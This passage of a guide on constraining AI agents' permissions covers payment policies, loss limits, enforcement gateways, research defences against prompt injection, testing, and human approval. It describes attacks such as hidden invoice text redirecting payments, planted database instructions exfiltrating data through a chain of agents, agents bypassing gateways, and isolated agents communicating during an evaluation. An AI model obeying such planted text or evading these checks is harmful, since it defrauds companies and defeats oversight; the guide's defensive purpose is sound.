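- **Σ (sigma), the state.** This covers the facts at that moment, such as how much the agent has already paid today. In the previous section, σ was the name of the decision function itself.
- **P, the policy.** This is the set of rules in force.

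Each rule has a test for the tool's name, a test for its arguments, a test for the state, and an outcome. It applies only when all three tests pass. For example, a rule might allow the payment tool to pay up to $5,000 if the day's total would stay within $40,000.

The software applies the first rule in the company's list that matches an action, so the order of the rules matters. If a rule that allows payments up to $5,000 comes before one that refuses vendors with new bank details, a $3,000 payment to such a vendor will go through. The company should put refusals first, then the cases that need a person, then the actions it allows.

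The allowed action set also needs a final rule that refuses everything the other rules don't allow. In the procedure Jin and colleagues describe, the software rejects unknown tools but allows a known tool that matches no rule, unless someone has marked that tool as needing confirmation. Without the final rule, what a company intends as an allow list may work as a deny list.

The facts a rule checks must also come from a source the model can't control. *Agentao* includes an example of a customer support agent that can draft replies freely but can send one only if its confidence is at least 0.9. The software enforces this threshold, but the model supplies the confidence value as an argument, so an attacker who controls the model's output can set it to 1.

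### Name an owner and an expiry date

Permissions can outlast the reason for granting them. Surapani and colleagues call this "authorization decay" and note that a login may still work after the task is finished or the user has changed the instructions. An expiry date forces the owner to decide whether the agent still needs its permissions. The owner also answers for the agent's mistakes and hears from employees when the policy blocks their work.

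Terminal 3, a data privacy company in IMDA's case studies, renews its payroll agent's authority every month. Before each run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that lists the employee records the agent may use, the limits on expense claims and the most the agent may transfer, which is the total of base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks anything outside it. An attacker who takes over the agent in May can't use the credential for April's payroll.

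### A policy for paying invoices

A hypothetical furniture maker wants an agent to pay its routine invoices. The head of accounts payable owns the policy, which expires after 90 days. If nobody renews it, the agent can still prepare payments but can't make them.

The agent may read invoices, purchase orders and vendor records. Its payment tool takes an invoice number, an order number and an amount, but not a bank account number, which the payment software looks up in the vendor's record. The software always pays by ACH, which leaves the company some time to reverse a mistake. The software blocks every other action, including changes to vendor records and purchase orders.

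The agent can make a payment by itself only if it passes all of these checks:

| Check | Where the fact comes from | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor is on file | Vendor records | Refuse |
| The vendor's bank details have not changed for 30 days | Change log for vendor records | Refuse |
| The company has not already paid the invoice | Payment records | Refuse |
| The amount is above zero | Proposed payment | Refuse |
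| The amount is no more than $5,000 | Proposed payment | Ask |
| The payment matches an approved purchase order from the same vendor, with enough money left on it | Purchasing system | Ask |
| The agent's own payments in the past 24 hours, including this one, total no more than $40,000 | Payment software | Ask, and alert the owner |

If a payment fails several checks, refusal takes priority over "ask". "Ask" means an employee decides whether to release the payment with their own login. Payments released this way don't count towards the agent's total.

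Suppose the agent has paid $37,000 since yesterday afternoon and proposes paying a timber supplier $4,200. The vendor and the order are fine, and the amount is below $5,000. But the payment would bring the total to $41,200, which is over the limit for total payments, so the proposal goes to an employee for review.

The policy blocks payments to vendors with new bank details because an employee would probably approve them, as in the packaging supplier example. The blocked invoice goes to someone who phones the vendor on the old number before paying it by hand.

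If the vendor sends no invoice for a month, a thief's account could pass the 30-day check without anyone having phoned. The company should therefore confirm every change when it happens and treat the waiting period as a backup.

### The worst loss

To calculate the worst loss, assume that an attacker controls everything the model outputs and can satisfy the vendor and order checks. This could happen if a dishonest vendor is already on file and has large open orders. The agent can then make eight payments of $5,000 before it reaches its total:

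8 × $5,000 = $40,000 a day

If the company takes two days to notice, it loses twice as much:

2 × $40,000 = $80,000

This figure excludes payments that an employee wrongly approves, and it depends on measuring the total over the past 24 hours. If the total reset at midnight instead, the 48 hours from noon on Monday to noon on Wednesday would span three dates, and the agent could pay out $120,000.

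A cap on each payment can't replace a limit on the total, because an attacker can split a large payment into small ones. Suppose the dishonest vendor has an open order for $48,000 and delivers nothing. A single invoice for $48,000 would exceed the cap and go to an employee for review. If the vendor sends ten invoices for $4,800 instead, each is under the cap. If the cap were reduced to $1,000, the vendor could send 48 invoices.

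With the limit on the total in place, the agent still pays eight of the ten fraudulent invoices, or $38,400, but the ninth goes to an employee for review. This gives the company a chance to notice the fraud before it loses the rest. Also checking that the warehouse has recorded a delivery would stop this vendor at the first invoice.

The difference is much larger for an attacker with many open orders. With only the $5,000 cap on each payment, an agent making 60 payments an hour for two days could pay out 60 × 48 × $5,000 = $14.4 million, or the whole account balance if that is smaller.

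A company can also use the calculation in reverse to choose its daily total:

daily total = largest acceptable loss ÷ days until someone notices

The retailer in the earlier example considered a $25,000 loss serious. If it takes two days to detect a problem, its daily total would have to be below $12,500. If that is too low for a busy Friday, the retailer can check its payments every day and nearly double the total.

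A daily limit on total spending won't catch a thief who takes $4,000 a week. The policy in *AESP* also sets weekly and monthly limits. Separate monthly limits for each vendor would help more, because such a small theft could go unnoticed in the company's overall spending.

### A policy for isolating workstations

A company could give its security agent a shorter policy:

- **Allow:** The agent isolates up to three ordinary workstations in any hour. Software releases each one after four hours unless an analyst extends the isolation.
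- **Ask:** The agent wants to isolate a fourth workstation within an hour, a server or an administrator's computer.
- **Refuse:** The agent attempts anything else, including isolating the same workstation twice in a day or editing the list of ordinary workstations.

Under these limits, the agent can keep at most 3 × 4 = 12 workstations offline at once without approval. If every alarm is false and each employee loses $300 of work, as in the earlier laptop example, this costs the company $3,600.

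Automatic release limits the harm from a false alarm, but it also reconnects a machine that an intruder has taken over. Every isolation should therefore alert an analyst who can investigate within four hours. A company with nobody on duty overnight could set the release for mid-morning, after its analysts have had time to investigate.

If ransomware reaches 40 workstations in ten minutes, the hourly limit lets the agent isolate only three before it has to ask for approval. A higher limit would help in that attack, but it would also let a faulty agent disconnect more employees.

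### A policy for drafting court documents

The litigation agent's policy can be even simpler, because it has only two outcomes:

- **Allow:** The agent searches one legal database, reads the files for its assigned case and saves new drafts in that case's review folder.
- **Refuse:** The agent attempts anything else.

The agent has no login for the court's filing system or the firm's email, so a lawyer has to open and submit each draft to file it. This takes a few minutes per document, which is little time given that a bad filing can end a case.

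The firm should check the folder as carefully as it checks the agent. If the firm's software automatically shares the folder with the client, saving a draft there amounts to sending the client advice. The agent should be able to create files but not replace them. Otherwise, it could overwrite a lawyer's corrections just before the lawyer files the document.

### When the set is too tight

Restricting an agent's actions can make it safer but less useful. Sankar and colleagues tested a policy that let agents read data but not change it. The policy cut the share of direct attacks that succeeded from 57.9% to 5.9%, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agents completed from 53.1% to 12.5%. In the medical tests, it blocked patient registration. The telecom tasks rarely required changing data, and agents completed about 75% of them with or without the policy.

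A strict policy can also make a company less safe if employees work around it. An employee who is tired of refusals may give the agent their own password, which removes the limits. Surapani and colleagues recommend measuring wrongful refusals and the burden on users as well as the attacks a policy prevents.

Some wrongful refusals come from small mismatches between the policy and the data. In tests by Tiffany and colleagues, one policy named a hotel "London Luxury Hotel", but the database listed it as "London Luxury". Other policies left out a tool the agent needed to read data. Someone who knows the company's records could find many such errors by comparing a draft policy with last month's work.

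Adding conditions can make a policy less restrictive. A cautious policy author who can only allow or block the email tool will often block it, but one who can limit emails to a single recipient can safely allow it. On a set of long tasks, Tiffany and colleagues found that agents with detailed policies completed more tasks than agents with simple lists of permitted tools. The detailed policies also blocked 64.6% of attacks when an attacker fully controlled the agent, compared with 32.4% for the simple lists.

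The software should also give the agent a reason when it refuses an action. Without one, the agent has to guess what was wrong and may repeat the same call. In tests by Sankar and colleagues, agents met the missing requirement and completed the action 34 times after a bare refusal, and 48 times when the software named the broken rule and gave a hint.

### Open-ended tasks

A policy for a general assistant is much harder to write than one for an agent that only pays invoices, because the right permissions change with each request. Tiffany and colleagues give the example of a tool that sends money. The agent needs the tool when a user asks it to refund "the person who sent me money last week", but not when the user asks it to summarize an inbox.

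Mobile apps seldom have this problem. As Christodorescu and colleagues point out, an app usually has one purpose, so its developer can choose its permissions before anyone installs it. A company can make agents more like apps by dividing the work among several of them, so that the agent that summarises the inbox, for example, has no payment tool. IMDA recommends this for OpenClaw, the personal assistant software from the gym example, and warns against creating a single "all-powerful" agent.

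A model can also write a new policy for each request. *ClawGuard* (2026), for example, instructs the model to leave out permissions the task doesn't require, and to have the agent ask the user when it's unclear whether a permission is needed.

Even then, some requests contain too little information at the start to determine which actions to allow. If a user says "Do the tasks on my to-do list" and the list is on a web page, the agent might need any of its tools. Tiffany and colleagues' system initially allows the agent only to open that page, then writes further rules based on the tasks it finds there.

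This is better than allowing every tool from the start, but anyone who can edit the page can influence what the agent may do. A thief could add "pay this invoice" to the list. The company still needs a fixed outer limit that no task can expand. For example, if the agent's login doesn't work on the company's bank account, the agent can't pay the thief's invoice from it.

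## How to enforce the set and check that it holds

The furniture maker's invoice policy doesn't limit payments until software checks each one against it and refuses those that break it. That software can run at several points between the model and the bank. A check at any one point stops some bad payments and misses others, so most companies need checks at more than one.

### Five places to stop a payment

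Suppose a dishonest supplier hides text in an invoice that tells the furniture maker's agent to send $30,000 to a new bank account.

The tool list is the first obstacle. The agent's payment tool doesn't accept a bank account number, so the model can't specify the new account. A tool list blocks any action that no tool can carry out, but it doesn't limit how the agent uses the tools it has. If the supplier is already on file and has a large open order, an attacker can instead use the hidden text to request $30,000 on that order, and the payment tool accepts the request.

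The policy check comes next and usually runs in a gateway, a program that relays calls between the agent and its tools. The gateway compares the $30,000 with the $5,000 limit and sends the payment to an employee. Unlike a tool list, it can check amounts, totals and the order of calls. But it lets through a $4,800 payment on the same order, and it can't check requests that reach the payment software by another route.

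An agent that can run its own code might bypass the gateway and send a request directly to the payment software. If only the gateway holds the login for that software, the request fails. If the agent holds the login, it can do whatever the login allows, and logins usually restrict actions less precisely than policies do. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, give the example of a user who lets an agent send one summary to Alice. The written policy names both Alice and the summary, but the credential grants general permission to send mail, so the mail server can check the credential correctly and still deliver a different document to Bob.

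The receiving system, here the payment software and then the bank, handles the final request whichever route it took. It is the best place to limit total spending because it can count payments from all agents together. It can also refuse to pay the same invoice twice. However, the furniture maker doesn't set the bank's rules, and the bank can't tell whether the supplier delivered anything.

Finally, a sandbox is a closed environment that restricts which files, programs and network addresses the agent can use. If the gateway is the only address the agent can reach, its code can't contact the payment software directly or open the bank's website. The sandbox doesn't inspect what goes through the permitted connection, so it has no effect on the $4,800 payment. Companies also need to test that the sandbox isolates the agent. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August 2026 that supposedly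 isolated agents had communicated with one another during an evaluation in July.

The $4,800 payment gets past all five, and only the daily total of $40,000 limits how often the agent can repeat it.

### Check every route, at every call

A policy check can refuse only the calls that reach it. Listing the ways an effect could happen, instead of the agent's tools, helps to find the routes that bypass the check. Money can leave the furniture maker's account through the payment tool, the bank's website, a change to a payment an employee has already scheduled, or a shared folder from which the payment software imports files every night. The company has to block or check each route the agent can use.

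Zhou and Zhang express this requirement as a formula:

α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

P is the approved policy, and M(P) is the set of credentials and rules that implement it. E gives every effect those controls allow, and α translates the effects into the policy's own terms. The symbol ⊆ means that everything on the left must also be in ⟦P⟧, the effects the policy permits. In the mail example, a message to Bob is on the left but not on the right, so the implementation allows something the policy doesn't.

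An agent's built-in tools are easy to overlook. In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) describe a policy checker that users can place between an agent and its external tools without changing the agent's code. They warn that the checker can't protect built-in tools when it is set up this way, because calls to those tools never pass through it. A developer can check these calls too by adding the checker to the agent's own software.

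The check also has to run at every call. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies describe a customer support system that grants broad permissions at start-up and reuses those stored decisions. An attacker takes over a third-party scheduling component. Because the system doesn't recheck permissions, the attacker can use sensitive account functions and then move to the agents that handle billing and refunds. The agencies recommend a central policy decision for each request.

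Checking an action again seldom takes long enough to justify reusing an old decision. In tests by Tiffany and colleagues, the fixed rules took less than a millisecond per step. An old decision can also become wrong without any attack. If a vendor's bank details change at 10 am, a permission from 9 am is based on outdated details. Likewise, a payment that waits in a queue overnight needs another check before the software releases it.

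Revoking a permission doesn't cancel a request the agent has already sent. If a payment times out and the owner then revokes the agent's access, the agent can't try again, but the original payment may still go through. Someone has to check the payment's status with the payment service.

### Amazon's policy gateway

Companies can buy a gateway that does this checking. Amazon Web Services (AWS) made its version generally available in March 2026. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), the policies sit outside the agent's code, so a security or compliance team can change them without changing the agent. The team stores its policies in a policy engine and attaches the engine to a gateway, which checks each request before allowing access to a tool.

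The policies use Cedar, an open-source language that AWS developed. AWS chose it because people can read it and automated reasoning software can analyse it. Cedar refuses any request that no "permit" rule covers, and a "forbid" rule overrides every permit.

AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives the example of a refund tool that only a user called John may use, for refunds of $500 or less. Leaving out the technical identifiers, the rule is:

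permit process_refund when username == "John" and amount < 500

This code doesn't quite match the requirement, because it refuses a refund of exactly $500. This error makes the policy stricter, so the only harm is an annoyed customer, but an error in the other direction would allow refunds that the requirement forbids. The rule also doesn't limit total refunds, so another control has to.

AWS also lets people write a rule in plain English and converts it to Cedar. This helps a compliance officer who can't program, but someone should still read and test the result.

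### Five research designs

A shop can write fixed rules for refunds, but a general assistant's tasks keep changing, so researchers have built systems that adjust an agent's limits to its task or situation. They often test these systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in banking, travel, messaging and office work, with attackers' instructions hidden in the emails, files and web pages that the agent reads.

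CaMeL, from 2025, separates planning from reading untrusted text. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that one model receives only the user's request and writes a short program that determines which tools the agent can call. Another model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. A malicious email can change a value in the program, such as the wording of a summary, but can't add a step. CaMeL also tracks where each value came from, so a policy can stop private data from going to the wrong person.

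In Progent, a model writes rules from the user's request, and ordinary software checks every tool call against them. The model can propose new rules as the agent learns more. A solver, which is a program that can prove statements about every possible call, then tests whether

A(new policy) ⊆ A(old policy)

where A is the set of calls that a policy allows. If the test passes, the new policy only narrows the agent's permissions and takes effect automatically. Otherwise it needs approval.

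In *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a model drafts the policy before anyone uses the agent. A solver searches the draft for cases that would break a safety requirement, and administrators review the rules before freezing them. Fixed software then decides on each call, but a model still supplies some of the facts, such as whether an argument came from an untrusted source. If an attacker misleads that model, a correct rule could allow a harmful call.

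In Sapien, the system by Tiffany and colleagues, a model writes a policy from the user's request. The policy's rules can depend on what the agent has already done, as in the earlier Acme invoice example.

*Trident* (2026) describes a system for tasks whose steps depend on what the agent reads. One model plans, another reads untrusted text, and a third writes the policy. The planner never receives the text itself, but it can send the reading model questions that have a fixed set of answers, such as which of three known vendors sent an invoice.

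The table gives the main results reported for each design. AgentDyn has 60 tasks that often depend on instructions from other people. In 43 of ReplanInject's 45 tasks, the untrusted text partly determines what the agent should do.

| Design | Test | Successful attacks, without → with the design | Tasks completed, without → with the design | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Five models on AgentDojo tasks divided among several agents | 12.9% → 0.2% | 21.6 percentage points fewer, on a separate set of professional tasks | $0.034 a task against $0.012, with GPT-4.1 |
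| Progent | GPT-4o on AgentDojo, with every policy expansion approved | 39.9% → 1.0% | About the same | $0.028 a task against $0.012, with GPT-4.1; 6% of policy updates need approval |
| ActGov | Four models on AgentDyn | 3.6–11.1% → 0.4–0.7% | 47–77% → 43–67% | Ten rounds of drafting, plus human review, before use |
| Sapien | Four models on AgentDojo, assuming an attacker controls the agent | 100% → 5–7% | 1–5 fewer of 97 tasks | 66–144 seconds a task against 12–62 |
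| Trident | Four models on ReplanInject, with every request approved | 13–68% → 3–5% | 20–68% → 54–74%, during attacks | $0.10–$0.24 a task against $0.005–$0.045 |

The attack figures aren't directly comparable. Tiffany and colleagues assumed the attacker already controlled the agent, and checked whether the policy allowed any series of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. The other teams counted how often planted text worked, so their figures also depend on how susceptible the model is to such text.

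*Trident* compares three of the designs on the same tasks. Under attack, agents using GPT-4.1 completed 54.2% of ReplanInject tasks with Trident, 35.4% with Progent and 9.8% with CaMeL. No attack succeeded against CaMeL, but it has to write its program before reading the email that explains what to do. Zhang and colleagues found that CaMeL completed none of the AgentDyn tasks with any of the four models.

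Each team probably chose tests that suit its own design. Zhang and colleagues also drafted ActGov's policies using half of the benchmark's combinations of tasks and attacks, then tested on the other half, so some tasks may appear in both halves. When they applied policies drafted for AgentDojo to AgentDyn, no attack succeeded, but the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 60% to 10%. A company that uses this method should draft the policies from its own work.

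Newer models resist these attacks even without a defence. None of the 949 attacks in the tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues worked on GPT-5.5. They caution that stronger attacks adapted to their target have succeeded against every leading model that another group tested. The large improvements in the table therefore come mostly from older models. For a newer model, a better reason to use these designs is that their limits still hold when an attack works. CaMeL also lowers stronger models' scores less. The two strongest lost an average of 13.4 points on the professional tasks, compared with 21.6 for all five.

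Protecting each agent separately isn't always enough. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each running CaMeL, and asked it to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. An attacker had planted an instruction in the applicant database to send the data to an outside email address. The coordinating agent copied the summary, including the planted instruction, into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as trusted and emailed the data to that address. Passing instructions and data through separate channels prevented this in later tests, but reduced task completion by another 3.2 points on average.

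### How Trident's layers limit a payment

In an example from *Trident*, an office worker's manager, Jane, forwards a caterer's email about a team event. The worker tells an agent to do what the email asks, pay the invoice from the team account and let Jane know. Three layers of policy limit the agent:

- **The root policy** applies to every task. An administrator writes it in advance, and it might allow payments of up to $5,000 to three vendors on file. Neither the agent nor the user can change it.
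- **The task ceiling** applies to this request. A model writes it before the agent reads the email, and allows one payment and a few replies.
- **The task policy** lists what the agent may do right now. At first it allows the agent to read Jane's email and reply to her, but not to pay anyone. Once the agent has looked up the caterer in the vendor records, it also allows one payment to the account on file.

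Before the task starts, a solver checks that each layer stays inside the one above it:

A(task policy) ⊆ A(task ceiling) ⊆ A(root policy)

Suppose the email contains a planted line with new bank details. The root policy blocks any payment to that account without prompting for approval, so a tired user can't approve it by mistake. If the caterer charges a small fee for damage, a second payment to the account on file exceeds the task ceiling but is within the root policy, so the user can approve it once.

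The layers also catch payments that are split to stay under the limit. The ceiling limits both the number and size of payments, so an agent allowed one payment of up to $5,000 can't make three of $4,000 without approval.

Trident also limits how much the untrusted text can influence the plan, measured in bits. A yes-or-no answer counts as one bit, and a choice among three vendors counts as log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If the administrator allows β bits for answers and σ bits for signals such as a failed call, an attacker can choose among at most 2^(β+σ) courses of action.

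This guarantee is weaker than it sounds. A typical ReplanInject task used 19 to 26 bits for answers and 5 to 10 for signals. Even a budget of 20 bits for answers and 5 for signals would allow up to 2^25 (about 34 million) courses of action, some of which might be harmful. The budgets never ran out in the main tests, so the good results came from the policies, the hidden text and the user's review.

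The root policy made little difference in those tests. Replacing it with generic policies lowered the share of tasks that GPT-4.1 agents completed under attack from 54.2% to 52.5%. With the generic policies, the attack success rate rose from 4.1% to 5.8% if the user approved every request, but no attacks succeeded if the user rejected every request that showed the attacker's call. A hand-written root policy is still worthwhile for payments, because it limits what a careless approval can cost.

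### Should a model write the policy?

Tiffany and colleagues argue that a general assistant leaves little alternative to using one model to limit another, because no fixed policy suits every request. Although this may seem circular, they think the model that writes the policy is easier to protect than the agent, because it has a single, narrow job and normally works only from the user's request and the tools' documentation, so a malicious email can't reach it.

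*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that malicious text in a tool's result could trigger an update that loosens the rules. Progent's solver detects any loosening, but somebody still has to reject bad updates. In *Trident*'s tests, approving every update let 7.0% to 41.8% of ReplanInject attacks succeed against Progent. Shi and colleagues report that no AgentDojo attack succeeded when a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion.

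These results suggest that a policy-writing model is most dangerous when it reads text from strangers. It can still make ordinary mistakes without that text. In the tests by Tiffany and colleagues, one policy specified which scheduled payment the agent could edit but not who could receive the money. Another misnamed an argument, which left the real one without a limit. Vague requests also cause problems, because "handle my inbox" gives the model little reason to forbid anything.

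A model can also write policies that are too strict. When Zhang and colleagues removed the human review and shortened the drafting, attacks still almost never succeeded. But when there was no attack, the agents completed only 28% to 53% of tasks, depending on which model wrote the policy. The same agent had completed 60% with the reviewed policy.

For a job that stays the same every day, such as paying invoices, a person should write the policy, perhaps starting from a model's draft. For a general assistant, a model can set narrower permissions for each task, as long as it can't change an outer limit a person wrote. Progent also supports this, with general policies that its task policies can't override.

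### How enforcement fails

Failed enforcement is easy to miss, because a call that the software should have refused looks like any other successful call in the log.

An allow list can become incomplete without anyone editing it. Zhou and Zhang describe a tool that begins forwarding data to an outside service while its name and arguments stay the same, so every check still passes. The company might notice the change by monitoring its network traffic or comparing the tool's new version with the old one. Zhou and Zhang suggest recording what data each tool may send, who may receive it and what the tool may change, so that a new effect prompts a new review.

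A company can check whether its software is relying on outdated stored permissions by comparing the times of the agent's calls with the times of policy changes. For example, if an administrator withdraws a permission at noon and the agent uses it successfully at 12:05, the software is relying on an old decision.

Someone with few rights can use a trusted agent to do what they couldn't do themselves, and this is harder to notice because the log may contain only the agent's name. The gateway should record who made the request and check that person's rights as well as the agent's. AWS's refund rule does this by naming John. An action that the person's own login would not have allowed is a warning sign.

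A check can also allow a call whose content is harmful. Most of the attacks that got past Sapien, 82% on AgentDojo and 84% on a set of longer tasks, relied on content that fixed rules can't judge. In one of the longer tasks, the agent compiles interview feedback into a file, and the attacker wants it to change a candidate's rejection to "strong hire". The agent uses the right tool on the right file, so the change can be detected only by comparing the file with the original feedback. Another model can make this comparison, but the attacker may be able to mislead it too.

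Some harmful actions break no rule. Shi and colleagues say that Progent does not cover attacks that stay within the permissions the task needs, such as one that persuades a shopping agent to prefer the attacker's product. The $4,800 payment to the dishonest supplier also breaks no rule, so the gateway's log will show nothing unusual, but a stock count might show that the goods never arrived.

### A test procedure

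The company should test a copy of the system connected to a dummy bank account. The tester should write the tool calls by hand and send them with the agent's credentials. If the tester instead asks the agent to pay $50,000 and the model declines, the test shows only that the model behaved well that time.

1. Attempt every forbidden action by every route the agent might have. For the furniture maker, this includes changing a vendor's bank details through the gateway, through the payment software and through a second agent.
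2. Test values just above and just below each limit, and the limit itself. Also try zero, negative numbers and a missing amount.
3. Split a forbidden total into permitted parts. Send some of them at the same moment, some on either side of midnight, and some through different agents if they share the limit.
4. Withdraw a permission and use it immediately. Then repeat the test with a payment that was already waiting in a queue.
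5. Make a request as someone who lacks the right to the action, and check that the agent can't do it for them.
6. Switch off the policy check and confirm that payments stop. Then switch it back on and disconnect each source of facts, such as the log of changes to bank details.
7. Run a month of genuine invoices and count how many the policy wrongly blocks.

After each test, the tester should check the dummy bank account and the vendor records, because a gateway can report that it refused a payment that has already gone out by another route.

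For the furniture maker's policy, some of the tests would look like this:

| Test | Correct result |
|---|---|
| Pay $5,000.00 on a valid order | The payment goes through |
| Pay $5,000.01 on the same order | An employee has to decide |
| Pay −$5,000 | Refused |
| Pay a vendor whose bank details changed 29 days ago | Refused |
| Make eight payments of $5,000 within 24 hours, then one of $1 | The $1 payment goes to an employee, and the owner gets an alert |
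| After $36,000 of payments that day, send two of $3,000 at once | One goes through and an employee decides on the other |
| Send a payment again after a timeout | No second payment until someone knows what happened to the first |
| Pay any amount with the policy check switched off | No payment |

If a payment still goes through in the last test, either the gateway allows calls when its policy check is unavailable or the agent has a route that avoids the gateway. The company can tell which by disconnecting the gateway completely and trying again. If the payment still succeeds, it must have used another route.

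In a security system, if machines can't be isolated when the check fails, an intruder could disable the check first and then attack freely. The agent should still lose its permission when the check fails, but an alarm should call an analyst who can isolate the machine without going through the gateway.

The same tests should run again whenever someone changes a tool, a credential or the policy. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommend regularly assessing whether an agent can get around its safeguards. These assessments need a live agent, preferably directed by a skilled attacker, because the agent may find a route that the tester didn't think to list.

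## How to choose what a person approves, and when to change the limits

A test can confirm that the furniture maker's software sends a $5,000.01 payment to an employee for approval, but it can't confirm that the employee will notice a fraudulent invoice. People often approve bad requests, especially after a long run of good ones. A company should therefore ask for approval sparingly and check how well its reviewers catch bad requests.

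### Which actions belong with a person

An action should require a person's approval if it is too useful to prohibit but could do too much harm if automated, and if the reviewer can see enough to judge it. One example is a furniture maker's $12,000 payment to a regular timber supplier. The company needs the timber, a mistake would be expensive, and an employee can compare the invoice with the order and the delivery note in about two minutes.

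Companies can easily forget to ask whether the reviewer has enough information to judge a request. For example, a reviewer can't tell from a new account number whether it belongs to the supplier or a thief, so the furniture maker's policy blocks payments to recently changed accounts instead of asking a person to approve them.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies say that system designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Otherwise a prompt injection could cause the agent to skip approval. The agent can still ask extra questions. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. These questions are useful, but a company using an agent can't rely on it to ask them because nothing enforces that behaviour.

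The agencies also recommend approval by several agents for actions with moderate stakes, and by several agents plus a person for high stakes. At the furniture maker, a second agent could check the delivery records for payments between $2,000 and $5,000. For larger payments, an employee would decide after both agents had agreed. The second agent can catch ordinary mistakes before they take up the employee's time. But the same forgery can deceive both agents, so their agreement is a poor reason to raise the $5,000 limit.

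IMDA suggests four kinds of checkpoint for human approval:

- **High-stakes actions**, such as editing sensitive data, making a final decision in healthcare or law, or doing something that may create a liability.
- **Irreversible actions**, such as permanently deleting data, sending a message or making a payment.
- **Atypical behaviour**, such as opening a database outside the agent's usual work or choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median.
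- **Limits set by the user**, such as approval for any purchase above an amount the user chose.

A company that applied the second item literally would have someone approve every payment and email. The furniture maker can exempt small payments because its daily total already limits the loss. The checkpoint for atypical behaviour helps with cases no rule covers, such as three invoices in one day from a supplier that normally sends one a month. But the software needs a record of what is normal, which a new agent doesn't have.

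AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* adds a "notify" tier between acting freely and asking for approval, in which the agent acts and an operator receives a message. This tier suits actions that the operator can still undo after reading the message, such as isolating one laptop.

### What a sound approval looks like

A good approval request shows the exact payee, amount and invoice, which the software takes from the payment system and the original document. A message that says only "Approve payment to timber supplier?" gives an employee almost nothing to check. The approval covers only that payment and expires at the end of the day. If nobody answers, the software doesn't make the payment.

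These conditions prevent different mistakes. If an approval isn't tied to the exact details, an agent could get approval for $6,000 and then pay $60,000. If it never expires, an employee could approve a payment on Monday, the supplier's record could change on Tuesday, and the money could go to the wrong account on Thursday. Treating silence as refusal stops payments from going out unreviewed when the reviewer is ill, but it can also leave a genuine invoice unpaid. AWS recommends a time limit after which the request goes to a second reviewer or the system falls back to a safe default.

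For convenience, some approvals cover more than one action. In Tencent's CodeBuddy, a user's permission to edit files lasts for one session, while permission to run a command can be permanent. A permanent approval in effect adds a rule to the allowed action set, so only the policy's owner should be able to grant one for payments.

A reviewer can see every detail of a requested action and still miss what is wrong with it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. Hidden text in a vendor's note makes the agent copy the full invoice data into a file called report.csv, which the agent then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so the reviewer can spot the problem only by knowing where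 the file's contents came from.

The researchers tested four versions of the approval screen on 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 per version. Each volunteer decided on 12 requests, half of which were unsafe.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
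| Those details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated in a sentence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

More information clearly helped. The benefit of stating the consequence is less certain, because the difference between the last two screens could be due to chance. Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests, in a test where half the requests were unsafe. An employee who sees one unsafe request a year will probably do worse.

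Software did better when it could trace the data itself. In a separate test, Hossain and colleagues used software that recorded where each file's contents came from and blocked actions that broke the user's instruction. One agent did something unsafe in 52 of 120 runs without the software and in 6 of 120 with it. The same agent completed 104 of 120 harmless tasks without the software and 100 with it.

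### How many requests a person can review

If an agent sends 300 requests a day and each takes two minutes to check, the reviewer needs ten hours a day. Checking 15 requests would take half an hour. If a company gives one employee an hour a day to check all 300, that leaves 12 seconds for each, less than the volunteers spent on the least informative screen.

The furniture maker can cut its approval requests from 300 to 15 by letting its software decide the easy cases. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) also recommends human approval only for the actions that remain after software has blocked the dangerous ones and allowed the low-risk ones. Suppose 285 of the 300 invoices are small, match an order and fit within the $40,000 daily total. If the agent pays those by itself, the employee has time to open the other 15.

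An attacker could also make the agent send hundreds of harmless requests to hide a harmful one. The software should limit how many requests can wait at once and alert the owner when the agent reaches that limit. AWS recommends monitoring the length of the queue, which would also show when a reviewer has fallen behind.

Anthropic found that only 0.8% of agents' actions appeared irreversible, which suggests that the approval queue can be short. At that rate, an agent that takes 5,000 actions a day would take 40 irreversible ones, which a person could review in 80 minutes at two minutes each. A payment agent's share would be higher, though, and some reversible or read-only actions also need approval.

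### Over-trust and approval fatigue

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. Approval screens usually have this problem, because approving takes one click and rejecting means explaining why or doing the work by hand.

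The reviewer's background matters too. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) measured automation bias as how often people abandoned their own answer in an identification task to follow an AI recommendation. The rate was 9.0% among the general public and 3.9% among cadets at West Point, the US military academy. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Those four all tested experts on tasks that resembled their own work. An experienced accountant may therefore review invoices better than most experiments suggest.

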